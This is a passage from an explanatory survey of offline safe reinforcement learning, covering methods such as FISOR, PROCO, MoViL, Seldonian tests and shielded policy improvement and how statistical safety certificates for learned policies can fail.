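In the tests, a robot arm had to lift objects out of boxes without touching the sides, as in the game Operation. On one task, PARROT led to 6,332 violations in 50,000 steps, compared with 2,045 for an agent that learned from scratch and 610 for SAFER. SAFER had the fewest violations on all six tasks, though PARROT came close on two. Neither the additional variable nor the unsafe data was enough alone. A version of PARROT with such a variable had far more violations than SAFER, and when Slack and colleagues removed the variable from SAFER, the success rate on two tasks never exceeded 10%.

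In all three studies, unsafe data helped when the learner also had safe examples and a way of telling the two apart.

### Infeasible states

Removing recorded violations from the data can leave behind infeasible states, from which a violation was already unavoidable. For example, a car that needs 40 metres to stop still has a cost of zero when it is 30 metres from a wall, although it can no longer avoid the crash.

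Such states are common in carefully collected data. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a supervisor who stops a robot whenever it is about to hit something. The recording ends in a state that looks safe, although the robot would have crashed without the supervisor.

FISOR, which Zheng and co-authors introduced in 2024, learns to recognise infeasible states from recorded violations. In the form that Keswani and colleagues describe, a safe state has a hazard of $h(s)=-1$ and a violation has a hazard of 25. The learner estimates the worst hazard that lies ahead if the policy behaves as safely as possible from now on:

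$$Q_h(s,a)=h(s)+\gamma\max\{0,\;V_h(s')-h(s)\},\qquad V_h(s)=\min_a Q_h(s,a).$$

A state counts as feasible if $V_h(s)\le 0$. FISOR trains the policy to maximise reward in feasible states and to minimise future harm in infeasible ones.

With $\gamma=0.99$, the value is 25 at the moment of the crash. One step earlier, if there is no escape, it is −1 + 0.99 × 26 = 24.74, and two steps earlier it is 24.48. The warning spreads backwards until it reaches a state where the car can still brake in time. Without the crash in the data, every recorded hazard is −1, so every value is also −1 and the car 30 metres from the wall looks as safe as a parked one.

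Whether a method judges a recorded state to be dangerous also depends on which policy it assumes will act from there. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a beginner who keeps driving off narrow roads and concludes that narrow roads are dangerous. A critic that predicts what the beginner would do would also rate narrow roads as dangerous. Zhang and colleagues instead train the critic, on both safe and unsafe trajectories, to predict the outcome of the safest policy it can find, so it marks a state as dangerous only if an expert could not recover from it. This matters whenever the records come from clumsy or random behaviour, because their many failures would otherwise make the learner avoid places that a competent policy could use.

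### PROCO: generating the missing violations

Xue and colleagues measured how much FISOR depends on recorded violations. They removed all the unsafe data from 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks and trained several methods on what remained. FISOR was unsafe on all 17 tasks, with an average normalised cost of 10.70 against a limit of 1. Behaviour cloning, which is not designed to maximise reward, was also unsafe on all of them, but its average cost was lower, at 4.44.

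FISOR does far better when the data include unsafe trajectories. In tests by Keswani and colleagues, it stayed within budget on all 26 tasks. Nine of those tasks also appear, with the same budget, in the study by Xue and colleagues. On those nine, FISOR's average normalised cost was 0.39 with the unsafe data and 12.5 without. The two teams ran their experiments separately, but differences in set-up are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

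Their own method, PROCO, generates unsafe samples in a learned model instead of collecting them. It works in four steps:

1. A large language model writes a cost function from a description of the task and its safety rule. The instructions ask for a function stricter than the rule, so that states close to a violation also count as unsafe.
2. Several neural networks learn from the safe records to predict the next state.
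3. Starting from recorded states, the current policy acts for a few steps in this learned model, with some random noise. PROCO keeps only the simulated trajectories that reach an unsafe state.
4. A method such as FISOR learns which states are infeasible from the simulated violations and the relabelled records. Where the networks disagree about the next state, it assumes the most hazardous prediction.

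PROCO uses the simulated violations only to learn about hazards. It learns rewards and actions from the original records, so the policy never imitates a simulated crash. When Xue and colleagues used the simulated data to learn rewards and actions as well, the policy stayed safe but earned much less reward.

The stricter cost function compensates for errors in the learned model. Those errors grow with every simulated step, so the learner identifies an infeasible state more reliably when a state that counts as unsafe is only a few steps away. On navigation tasks, where the dynamics were harder to learn, longer simulations made the policies less safe.

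PROCO can be added to different offline methods, and Xue and colleagues tried it with three:

| Method | Safe tasks, of 17 | Average normalised cost | Average normalised reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0 | 10.70 | 0.50 |
| FISOR with PROCO | 15 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| CAPS | 1 | 4.96 | 0.38 |
| CAPS with PROCO | 12 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| LSPC | 2 | 6.99 | 0.38 |
| LSPC with PROCO | 8 | 1.44 | 0.19 |

The improvement in safety is large, but so is the loss of reward. On several tasks, FISOR with PROCO earned almost no reward. Its two safety failures were both on button-pressing tasks, with normalised costs of 1.15 and 2.76.

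PROCO also used some unsafe data. For each task, Xue and colleagues kept 100 unsafe samples to check the language model's cost function. The function had to mark all 100 as unsafe, and the share of safe records it marked as unsafe had to fall within a set range. If it failed, the language model received feedback and tried again. If no attempt passed, PROCO used the best one. Versions without this check had poor safety.

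If the samples were selected at random and the function had only one attempt, marking all 100 correctly would give 95% confidence that it misses less than 3% of such violations. Repeated attempts with feedback on the same samples weaken that conclusion. The test also cannot reveal a kind of violation that is missing from both the samples and the written description.

Xue and colleagues then restored 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the unsafe data. PROCO's reward hardly changed, but its cost rose moderately. They think the cost rose because part of the training still imitates the records, so more unsafe data pull the policy towards unsafe actions. PROCO remained much safer than FISOR while unsafe data were scarce. With all the unsafe data restored, adding PROCO to FISOR made it safer but reduced its reward.

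### Certifying the dataset

PROCO needs a safety rule that someone can write as a cost function. Haroon and Fleming consider settings where nobody can write one reliably, but a person can say which of two short clips looks safer and occasionally judge whether a whole episode went over budget. Their method, certified safety curation, uses these judgments to select trajectories for cloning.

A network learns a safety value $V(s)$ for each state from the comparisons. The model assumes that the probability of a person calling clip 1 safer than clip 2 is

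$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(v_1-v_2)}},$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the sums of $V$ over the states in each clip. The comparisons determine only these sums, so the value of a single state is unreliable. Averaging $V$ over a whole trajectory cancels much of the error, and this average is the trajectory's score.

Scoring whole trajectories matters even when the values are exact. Haroon and Fleming weighted each recorded action based on its true cost, so that the clone would mostly copy the safer ones. On two running tasks with a cost budget of 20, the resulting policies had costs of 235 and 169. Avoiding a hazard usually takes a sequence of actions, and weighting each action separately breaks that sequence up. A filter that selected short segments, with complete cost labels, produced safe policies on only two of the 15 tasks.

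This may also explain why cloning failed on all 17 tasks in the PROCO study. A dataset with no unsafe samples can still contain the steps that led up to a violation. On the running task for the four-legged Ant robot, cloning such data gave a cost of about 115, while Haroon and Fleming's clone of entirely safe trajectories had a cost of 6.

#### The bound and its 200 labels

To decide how many of the highest-scoring trajectories to keep, the method draws 200 trajectories at random and asks of each one whether it exceeded the budget. It first considers only the top 15% by score and tests whether more than 25% of them could be unsafe. If the labels rule that out with 90% confidence, it relaxes the threshold slightly and tests again. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last selection that passed. The guarantee is

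$$\Pr\bigl[\text{the method issues a certificate and more than 25\% of the selection is unsafe}\bigr]\;\le\;10\%.$$

This holds for any dataset and any way of scoring, provided that the scores were fixed before the draw.

For example, suppose 30 of the 200 labelled trajectories are in the top 15%. The first test passes only if at most four of the 30 are unsafe. If the true unsafe rate in the top group is 10%, this happens about 82% of the time. If the rate is 20%, the group still meets the 25% limit, but the chance of a certificate is only about 26%.

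If the first test fails, the method falls back on a cautious selection and labels it uncertified. This happened on 11 of the 15 tasks. Some datasets cannot pass, even with more labels, because more than 25% of their highest-scoring trajectories are unsafe. Haroon and Fleming tried raising the limit from 25% to 40% on nine tasks, and the method issued certificates on eight of them.

The 10% limit applies to the share of all runs that issue a false certificate, including runs that issue no certificate, so the share of certificates that are false can be higher. In 2,000 draws for each setting, at most 7.8% produced a false certificate. On the Ant task, however, fewer than 1% of draws produced a certificate, and all of those certificates were false. A user therefore needs to know how often the procedure would certify the dataset in question, a rate that Haroon and Fleming can estimate from the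 same 200 labels. If the rate is 80%, at most 12.5% of the certificates are false.

#### A safe dataset and an unsafe policy

Certified safety curation stayed within budget on 12 of the 15 tasks, but only four of those 12 had a certificate. More importantly, the certificate describes the training data and does not guarantee anything about the policy. The table shows average costs on six of the tasks.

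| Task | Budget | Clone of everything | Clone of safe trajectories only | Certified safety curation | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 20 | 106 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| PointGoal1 | 25 | 37 | 13 | 9 | Yes |
| Ant | 20 | 175 | 6 | 1 | No |
| Swimmer | 20 | 92 | 37 | 59 | No |
| PointButton2 | 25 | 67 | 33 | 28 | No |
| PointCircle2 | 25 | 159 | 44 | 87 | No |

On the last three tasks, even a policy cloned only from trajectories that were truly within the budget exceeded it. One reason is that a trajectory with a cost of 24 counts as safe when the budget is 25, so a clone that copies it almost perfectly can still go over. Another is that small errors can take a clone into states that no safe trajectory visited, where it has nothing to imitate. On Swimmer, only 14.5% of the trajectories the method selected were unsafe, well below the 25% limit, yet the policy's cost was almost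 three times the budget.

The value of a certified dataset also depends on the learner. Haroon and Fleming retrained the Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), which generates actions to match a requested reward and cost, on certified selections from four tasks, and all 36 runs were safe. When trained on the full data, CDT had exceeded the cost budget by nearly 50% on the two navigation tasks in this group. With the looser 40% limit, CDT exceeded the budget on every navigation task for at least one selection, while plain cloning was safe in 22 of 24 cases. Cloning mostly imitates the majority of trajectories, but a method conditioned on high rewards tends to imitate the trajectories that earned them, which are often unsafe.

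Haroon and Fleming generated all the comparisons and labels from the benchmarks' own cost functions, so they have not yet shown how well the method works with human judges. Anyone using the method still has to test the finished policy.

### Delete, relabel, down-weight or keep

Developers can remove an unsafe trajectory from the data that the policy imitates and still use it to teach the learner about costs.

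#### Deleting and relabelling

Deleting unsafe trajectories suits methods that only imitate the data, as long as enough safe trajectories remain. The deletion should cover whole trajectories, because the steps before a violation may have caused it. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) deletes every trajectory that exceeds the budget and then relabels the rest. Its policy, like CDT, takes the remaining budget as an input. Without relabeling, such a policy learns how to act on a budget of 10 mainly from the few trajectories whose total cost is almost exactly 10. The relabeling adds each trajectory's unused budget to all its labels, so a trajectory with a total cost of 4 starts with a label of 10 and ends with a label of 6. Every safe trajectory then becomes an example of how to stay within a budget of 10. The method was safe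 on 35 of 38 tasks.

Another kind of relabelling is useful when the records contain few or no violations. PROCO marks states near a danger as unsafe, which provides some of the information that recorded violations would have given. This works only if someone can describe the danger and the learned model is accurate enough to predict how the policy would reach it.

#### Down-weighting

Many offline methods keep all the data and give better actions more weight. A common weight is $e^{A/\tau}$, where $A$ estimates how much better the action is than the policy's usual choice and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights differ. Because the weight is exponential, overestimating $A$ by $3\tau$ gives an action about 20 times the weight it should have, so one misjudged dangerous action can outweigh many safe ones.

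Together with Haroon and Fleming's failed attempt to weight single actions, this is a reason for caution, though not for ruling the approach out. FISOR also uses weights, and it was safe on all 26 tasks when it had complete data. Keswani and colleagues replace the weights in FOCAL, their method from November 2026, with rules that depend on the estimated hazard:

| State | Recorded action | How FOCAL trains the policy |
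|---|---|---|
| Feasible | Safe | Stay close to the action, but move towards higher reward |
| Feasible | Unsafe | Leave the action out |
| Infeasible | Unsafe | Stay close to the action, but move towards less harm |

The hazard estimates are still trained on all the records. The last row is a reason not to delete every unsafe trajectory, since these may be the only records of what happens once a robot is in danger. FOCAL was also safe on all 26 tasks. Its average reward was higher than FISOR's in two of the three groups of tasks and about the same in the third. When Keswani and colleagues restored exponential weights to FOCAL, its cost exceeded the limit several times during training on both tasks they tried.

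#### Keeping every record for learning about danger

*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, November 2026) presents MoViL, a method that completely separates imitation from learning about danger. MoViL imitates only the 20% of within-budget trajectories with the highest reward, but it uses all the training records to learn which states are viable, meaning that some policy can stay safe from there forever.

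It does this one step at a time. Let $\mathcal{K}_0$ be the set of states that are not themselves violations. Then

$$\mathcal{K}_{k+1}=\{s\in\mathcal{K}_k:\text{some action is certain to lead to a state in }\mathcal{K}_k\}.$$

$\mathcal{K}_1$ leaves out states from which a violation on the next step is unavoidable, $\mathcal{K}_2$ leaves out those where it is unavoidable within two steps, and so on. Each round needs only a yes-or-no label, but FISOR uses discounted values, which decrease as the violation gets further away. With the numbers used earlier, the value of an infeasible state falls below zero when the crash is more than 324 steps away, so FISOR would count that state as feasible.

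MoViL has an explicit coverage condition. Suppose that transitions are deterministic and that, from every state in some safe region, the behaviour policy had at least a 15% probability of taking a safe action that stayed in the region. MoViL keeps a state if it estimates this probability to be at least 10%. If its estimates are never off by more than 5 percentage points, the learned set contains the whole region and no state from which a violation is inevitable.

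When coverage is too low, the learner errs on the side of caution. If braking is the only safe action in some state and the recorded drivers braked there 2% of the time, the learner eventually excludes that state even though it is safe. Inaccurate estimates are more dangerous because they can lead the learner to accept an infeasible state, and nobody can check the 5-point condition in states missing from the data.

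On a simulated car whose viable states are known, MoViL wrongly rejected 0.6% of viable states, compared with 5.5% for FISOR. MoViL was more accurate overall, but it wrongly accepted 0.4% of non-viable states, the kind of error that causes crashes, while FISOR accepted none.

During operation, MoViL executes the clone's action if it passes a learned safety check. Otherwise it chooses the action with the lowest predicted cost among ten candidates, even if that action also fails the check. It was safe on all 17 tasks, with average normalised costs of 0.04 on the robot tasks and 0.03 on the driving tasks. On the robot tasks, the clone alone got more reward but came close to the cost limit, so much of MoViL's safety margin came from the records that the clone did not imitate.

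A team that is still collecting data can avoid some of these problems. For example, if a supervisor stops a robot just before each collision, the team can record every intervention as a violation, which gives the learner examples of what to avoid without a crash.

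## Certifying the learned policy before and during deployment

Even a policy trained only on safe trajectories may exceed its safety limit, so clean training data are not enough to certify it. A team can instead test the finished policy on data not used in training. The guarantee then comes from the test and does not depend on the training method or on how many unsafe trajectories the training data included.

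### The Seldonian procedure

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), build such a test into the learning algorithm. They call algorithms of this kind Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. The user supplies a measure of undesirable behaviour $g$, which is above zero when a policy is unacceptable, and a tolerated error probability $\delta$. If $a(D)$ is the policy that algorithm $a$ returns from data $D$, the algorithm must satisfy

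$$\Pr\bigl[g(a(D))\le 0\bigr]\;\ge\;1-\delta .$$

For a cost budget, $g$ is the policy's expected cost minus $d$. The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the data at random into candidate data and safety data.
2. Use the candidate data to choose one policy that should earn a high reward and pass the test.
3. Use the safety data to calculate an upper confidence limit on that policy's expected cost.
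4. Return the policy if the limit is within the budget. Otherwise return "no solution found".

A common choice for step 3 is Student's $t$-test. If the safety data provide $m$ independent estimates of the cost, with average $\hat\mu$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma$, the upper limit is

$$\hat\mu+\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt m}\,t_{1-\delta,\,m-1},$$

where $t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$ is about 1.65 for 95% confidence and a large $m$. Suppose the budget is 25, the average cost is 22 and the standard deviation is 20. With 400 episodes the limit is 23.6, so the policy passes. With 100 episodes it is 25.3, and the algorithm returns "no solution found". That answer does not mean that the policy is unsafe, only that the data are too few to certify it.

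If step 2 considered only reward, most candidates would fail the test in step 3. The algorithm therefore predicts the test result from the candidate data. These predictions tend to be too optimistic, so *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, a tutorial from Thomas's group at UMass Amherst, doubles their margin of error. A bad prediction makes "no solution found" more likely but does not weaken the guarantee, which comes entirely from step 3.

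Thomas and his co-authors tried the procedure on a bolus calculator, which sets the insulin dose that a person with type 1 diabetes injects before a meal. Too much insulin causes dangerously low blood sugar. The data were days of simulated treatment under an initial policy, and the constraint was that a new policy must not make low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm met this constraint in all 200 trials and found improvements with one to five months of data. A similar algorithm without the test often made low blood sugar more common, even though its reward function penalised low blood sugar.

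That constraint is relative to the initial policy, so if the initial policy is dangerous, a certified replacement may be equally dangerous. UMass Amherst's *Advanced Topics* describes an alternative that compares the new policy with a fixed limit.

### Why the test needs fresh data

Suppose a learner runs each of 1,000 policies 299 times, and every policy has a true failure rate of 2%, twice the limit of 1%. A policy with no failures in 299 runs would pass a test of the limit at 95% confidence. Each policy has only a 0.24% chance of doing this, but the chance that at least one of the 1,000 does is 91%. If the learner picks the policy with the fewest failures and tests it on the same runs, it therefore has a 91% chance of certifying a policy that fails twice as often as the limit allows.

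The chosen policy's clean record was luck, so it would again have a 0.24% chance of passing on 299 new runs. Training a neural network causes the same problem without an explicit list of candidates, because each update shifts the network towards policies that score well on the training data.

The algorithm may use the candidate data any number of times, but it must not use the safety data until it has chosen a policy. A smaller safety set widens the margin of error, and a smaller candidate set produces a worse policy. The best way to split the data is an open question.

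### Direct trials

The simplest safety data come from running the policy. If it fails with probability $p$ in each run, the chance of $n$ independent runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation uses $\ln(1-p)\approx -p$, which is accurate when $p$ is small. Certifying a failure rate below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and a rate below 0.0001% takes about three million. Haroon and Fleming calculated such limits from 100 runs per policy, so even a policy with no failures would have an upper limit of 3%.

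A policy's failure rate has to be far below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. A policy that fails in 0.02% of runs, a fifth of the 0.1% limit, has only a 55% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. For a 90% chance, the failure rate must be about 28 times lower than the limit. A test that allows one failure is easier for a safe policy to pass but takes about 4,700 runs.

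The trials may be dangerous, because the test can reject an unsafe policy only after the policy fails. That may be acceptable for a warehouse robot behind a fence, but not for a policy that sets drug doses. Keeping the shield on makes the trials safer, but they then certify only the executed policy, which includes the shield.

Expected cost can be harder to certify than a failure rate. A policy that crashes in 1% of episodes, at a cost of 100 per crash, has an expected cost of 1. There is a 37% chance that it doesn't crash in 100 trials. The sample mean and standard deviation are then both zero, so a $t$-test gives an upper limit of zero and wrongly certifies the policy for a budget of 0.5. The error rate is 37% instead of the nominal 5%.

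The $t$-test fails here because it assumes that the average cost is normally distributed, which is far from true when the cost comes from rare events. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such approximations quasi-Seldonian. Hoeffding's inequality avoids the assumption and needs only a known maximum cost, but certifying a cost of at most 0.5 with it would take about 60,000 crash-free episodes. If every episode costs either 0 or 100, the exact calculation for failure rates needs only 598.

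### Importance weighting

Running an untested policy may be too dangerous even once. The tester can instead evaluate it using records from another policy, giving more weight to the trajectories that the new policy would produce more often than the other one did. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this is easier than learning a good policy from the same records, because the records need to cover only what the policy being tested does.

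Let $\pi$ be the new policy and $\beta$ the behaviour policy. The probability of a trajectory $\tau$ under $\pi$ is the probability of its starting state $s_0$ times the probabilities of every action and transition:

$$P_\pi(\tau)=P(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

Dividing by the same expression for $\beta$ cancels the starting state and all the transition probabilities, which are the same for both policies. The ratio that remains is the weight:

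$$w(\tau)=\frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{P_\beta(\tau)}=\prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t\mid s_t)} .$$

If $C(\tau)$ is the trajectory's total cost, then

$$J_c(\pi)=\sum_\tau P_\pi(\tau)\,C(\tau)=\sum_\tau P_\beta(\tau)\,w(\tau)\,C(\tau)=\mathbb{E}_\beta[w\,C].$$

The average weighted cost in the records is therefore an unbiased estimate of the new policy's cost, and computing it requires no model of the environment. But the tester must know the probabilities in $\beta$, which hospitals rarely record, and $\beta$ must have some chance of taking every action that $\pi$ might take.

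Importance sampling can fail on long trajectories because it multiplies the probability ratios from every step. Suppose doctors choose a certain treatment 90% of the time at each step and the new policy chooses it 99% of the time. The ratio at each step is only 1.1, but a trajectory with that treatment at all 100 steps has a weight of $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800. The new policy would produce such a trajectory in 37% of episodes, compared with one in about 38,000 for the doctors. A dataset of 1,000 episodes from the doctors has a 97% chance of containing none. The estimate would then leave out more than a third of the new policy's episodes, and if the harm occurs in those episodes, the policy will look safe.

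The last column below uses the average squared weight, a common rule of thumb, to estimate how many records provide as much information as one direct run.

| Steps per episode | Weight if every step has the usual treatment | Records worth one direct run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 50 | 117 | 74 |
| 100 | 13,800 | 5,500 |
| 200 | 190 million | 31 million |

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) calls this exponential growth the curse of horizon. A common remedy is to weight the cost at each step only by the ratios up to that step. But *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) proves that this does not always reduce the variance when episodes have a fixed length.

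The 2018 method weights individual steps by how often each policy visits the state, so it doesn't multiply ratios over time. In its motivating example, the states form a circle, and one policy mostly moves clockwise while the other mostly moves anticlockwise. Their trajectories are very different, but both policies visit every state equally often, so the weight is just the ratio of their probabilities of taking a single action. In a real problem, the tester has to estimate how often the new policy would visit each state, and an error in that estimate can make a dangerous policy look safe.

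A safety test can at least make missing records count against the policy. If $C_{\max}$ is the highest possible cost, the tester calculates a lower confidence limit on

$$\mathbb{E}_\beta\bigl[w\,(C_{\max}-C)\bigr]=C_{\max}-J_c(\pi)$$

and subtracts it from $C_{\max}$ to get an upper limit on cost. Nothing in the average is negative, so capping the largest weights can only lower it, which raises the upper limit on cost. In the example, the 37% of episodes that the records miss then count as maximally harmful, and the likely result is "no solution found". This is safer than a false certificate, though it leaves the user with no new policy.

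Recent work still uses limits of this kind. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025) splits its logged data in two and requires a policy's value to exceed a threshold with high confidence. *Hi-CoLA* (2026) learns a lower limit on performance from a transit service's operating data and uses that limit to decide whether a new policy should replace the current one. Both methods assess average performance, which can improve without reducing harm if the reward does not include the harm.

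### Safe policy improvement with a shield from the dataset

A different approach uses the dataset to build safety into the policy. Safe policy improvement starts from the behaviour policy, or baseline, and looks for a policy that is probably no worse, within a small permitted margin. A well-known version, SPIBB, copies the baseline wherever the dataset has too few examples of an action and improves on it elsewhere. SPIBB assumes that the baseline is safe and measures improvement by reward, so it does not limit how dangerous the new policy can be.

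Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a shield that they compute from the same dataset. They put an interval around the estimated probability of each transition. If an action appears $N$ times in a given state, the interval extends on each side by

$$\eta=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_T)}{2N}},$$

where $\delta_T$ is the permitted error divided by the number of transitions, so that all the intervals hold together. In one benchmark, with 50 states, four actions and four possible next states for each, there are up to 800 transitions. For 90% confidence overall, the margins are:

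| Times the action appears in that state | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 3 | More than 100 |
| 100 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 7 |
| 10,000 | 2.2 |

These margins come from Hoeffding's inequality and are wide for rare events. With 1,000 tries, no slips and 1,000 probabilities to cover at 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality puts the upper limit on the chance of a slip at 7.3%, while the Clopper–Pearson intervals that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used put it at 1.1%. Galesloot and colleagues chose Hoeffding's inequality for its simplicity. The inequality applies to raw frequencies, but they centre the intervals on estimates that lean towards equal probabilities, so the stated confidence is only approximate.

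The shield calculates each action's risk as TempestPy does, but it uses the worst-case probabilities within the intervals and also counts never reaching a target as a failure. It blocks an action if this risk is at or above a threshold. The algorithm then removes blocked actions from the baseline, spreads their probability evenly over the allowed ones, and runs SPIBB with only allowed actions. The baseline doesn't have to be safe, because the shield corrects it first.

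The theorem assumes that the designer knows which states are unsafe, which are targets and which transitions are possible, and that every state has at least one action that meets the threshold. Under these assumptions, every allowed action is below the threshold in the real environment, with the stated confidence. However, the threshold applies to each action separately, so it does not limit the risk over a whole run, as with the repeated shortcut.

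Galesloot and colleagues repeated each experiment 1,000 times on four benchmarks, including an icy grid with holes and a Pacman maze with 118,000 states. The shield helped most when data were scarce. In Pacman, the average of the worst 1% of shielded runs was better than the average of all unshielded runs at every dataset size. On the icy grid, shielded policies trained on small datasets avoided the holes but never reached the goal, while unshielded policies failed at both. With enough data, shielded and unshielded methods performed about equally well.

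These comparisons mostly measure reward, so they do not confirm that failure rates were below the threshold. A negative average reward implies that the policy sometimes enters an unsafe state, but a positive one does not rule this out. In some benchmarks, the shielded baseline performed worse as the dataset grew, because narrower intervals let more of its risky actions pass the same threshold. A designer who collects more data may therefore need to lower the threshold to keep the same protection.

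### Provably Lifetime Safe RL

Direct trials can begin cautiously if the policy has a setting that makes it safer or bolder. The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) has two such settings, its target returns for reward and cost. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) found that CDT's actual cost could be well above or well below the target, depending on the task.

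Their method, Provably Lifetime Safe RL (PLS), trains a CDT on records, leaves the network unchanged and tunes only the two targets while the policy operates. It models how cost depends on the targets with a Gaussian process, which predicts values between measured points and attaches an error bar to each prediction. PLS begins with targets known to be safe, runs the policy for 20 episodes and updates the model. It may then try other targets if

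$$\text{predicted cost}+\alpha\times\text{error bar}\;\le\;d .$$

PLS first chooses targets that will reveal more safe options. Once it has learned enough about these options, it searches for the one with the highest reward.

The multiplier $\alpha$ grows with the number of tests. With 1,000 possible pairs of targets and 95% confidence, it is 4.6 in the first round and 6.0 in the fiftieth. If the predicted cost is 12 and the error bar is 1.5, the upper limit rises from 18.8 to 21.1, so with a budget of 20 the prediction would pass in the first round but not in the fiftieth. This growth keeps the chance of any mistake below 5% however long the tuning continues, so the theorem guarantees with 95% confidence that every pair of targets PLS tries has an expected cost within the budget. Because the network trains offline, the guarantee covers both learning and operation.

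The method depends on a safe starting point. Wachi and colleagues suggest starting with a very low target cost, but their measurements show that a CDT can exceed its target, so separate evidence is needed that the first pair of reward and cost targets is safe. In the experiments, they started with a target cost between 0 and 5 and a range of target rewards chosen for each task.

The proof also assumes that the Gaussian process describes the real relationship between targets and costs, that measurement noise follows a bell curve, and that the designer knows the maximum rate at which cost can change between pairs of targets. A separate theorem supports the first assumption for large datasets and nearly deterministic environments. The experiments used a maximum rate of zero, which would mean that cost never changes. The published rule, taken literally, would then allow every pair of targets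 as soon as one passed, so the protection in practice presumably came from the error bar for each pair.

PLS stayed within budgets of both 20 and 40 on all nine simulated tasks. Each of the six other methods exceeded each budget on at least one task. CDT is the most informative comparison because it uses the same kind of network as PLS and differs only in the targets. The table shows results for four of the tasks with a budget of 20. Costs are divided by the budget, so the limit is 1.

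| Task | CDT cost | PLS cost | CDT reward | PLS reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-Circle | 2.23 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Drone-Circle | 1.12 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Ant-Run | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Hopper-Velocity | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.83 |

On the first two tasks, tuning brought an unsafe policy within the budget with a small loss of reward. On Hopper-Velocity, CDT had left most of the budget unused, and PLS used some of it to increase reward. PLS had an advantage in the comparison because it could run episodes on the task before the final measurement and the other methods could not. Wachi and colleagues also report that a few pairs of targets exceeded the budget during tuning, but PLS quickly returned to safe ones. Each measurement averages only 20 episodes, which will usually miss rare disasters, so PLS is much better suited to frequent, moderate costs.

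### What voids a certificate

A certificate applies only to the tested policy under the test conditions. Suppose a robot falls in 0.05% of runs on dry floors and 5% on wet ones. If 1% of the test runs are on wet floors, its failure rate in the test is just under 0.1%. In a winter when 20% of floors are wet, the same robot's failure rate is about 1%. Certificates from simulated trials have the same problem when the simulator differs from the real system. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies a Seldonian test to language models and likewise assumes that users' prompts stay the same after training. UMass Amherst's *Seldonian Machine Learning Toolkit* lists extensions for conditions that drift over time or differ between populations, but the designer still has to anticipate the kind of change.

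Counting dependent trials as independent makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If a team runs a robot 100 times a day for 30 days, and the weather determines whether all of a day's runs are dangerous, the team has 30 independent observations, not 3,000. If the month passes without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 10% of days, not 0.1% of runs. Successive days of one patient's treatment may also be dependent.

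Wrong cost labels affect the test directly. If inspectors miss a fifth of all failures at random, a certified limit of 0.1% should be 0.125%, which is easy to correct. If the labels omit a whole type of harm, such as damage that appears a week later, no number of clean runs can limit how often it occurs. Thomas and colleagues state that their framework does not cover undesirable behaviour that the user never considered. Mislabelled training data are less serious, because they may produce a bad candidate policy but cannot make it pass a valid test.

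Repeated testing gives an unsafe policy more chances to pass. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) proposed repeating a certified improvement step and bounded the chance of ever accepting a bad policy at $2\delta$. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected the bound to $k\delta$ for $k$ rounds. With $\delta=0.05$, the bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds. Dividing $\delta$ by 20 brings it back to 5%, but certifying a failure rate below 0.1% then takes about 6,000 failure-free runs per round instead of 3,000.

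Extending a failed test also amounts to repeating it. Suppose a tester sees one failure in 3,000 runs, continues to 4,700 and applies the rule that permits one failure. A policy exactly at the limit then has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of the intended 5%. For the same reason, if the algorithm returns "no solution found", the next attempt needs new safety data.

A certificate does not apply to the new policy that further training produces. This is also true when a policy keeps learning during operation, even if every update seems to improve it. PLS can adjust its policy during operation because its theorem covers every permitted pair of targets in advance and the network never changes. If the operator retrained the network, the earlier cost measurements would not apply to the new policy, and tuning would have to start again from targets known to be safe.

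## Language models trained with safety constraints

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. A chatbot's trajectory is one response to a user's prompt, while a tool-using agent's trajectory includes all its reasoning, tool calls and their results. Developers often collect unsafe trajectories on purpose, because training a network to estimate harm requires harmful examples. Collecting them also does far less damage than crashing a robot, as long as only annotators read the harmful text.

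### Safe RLHF

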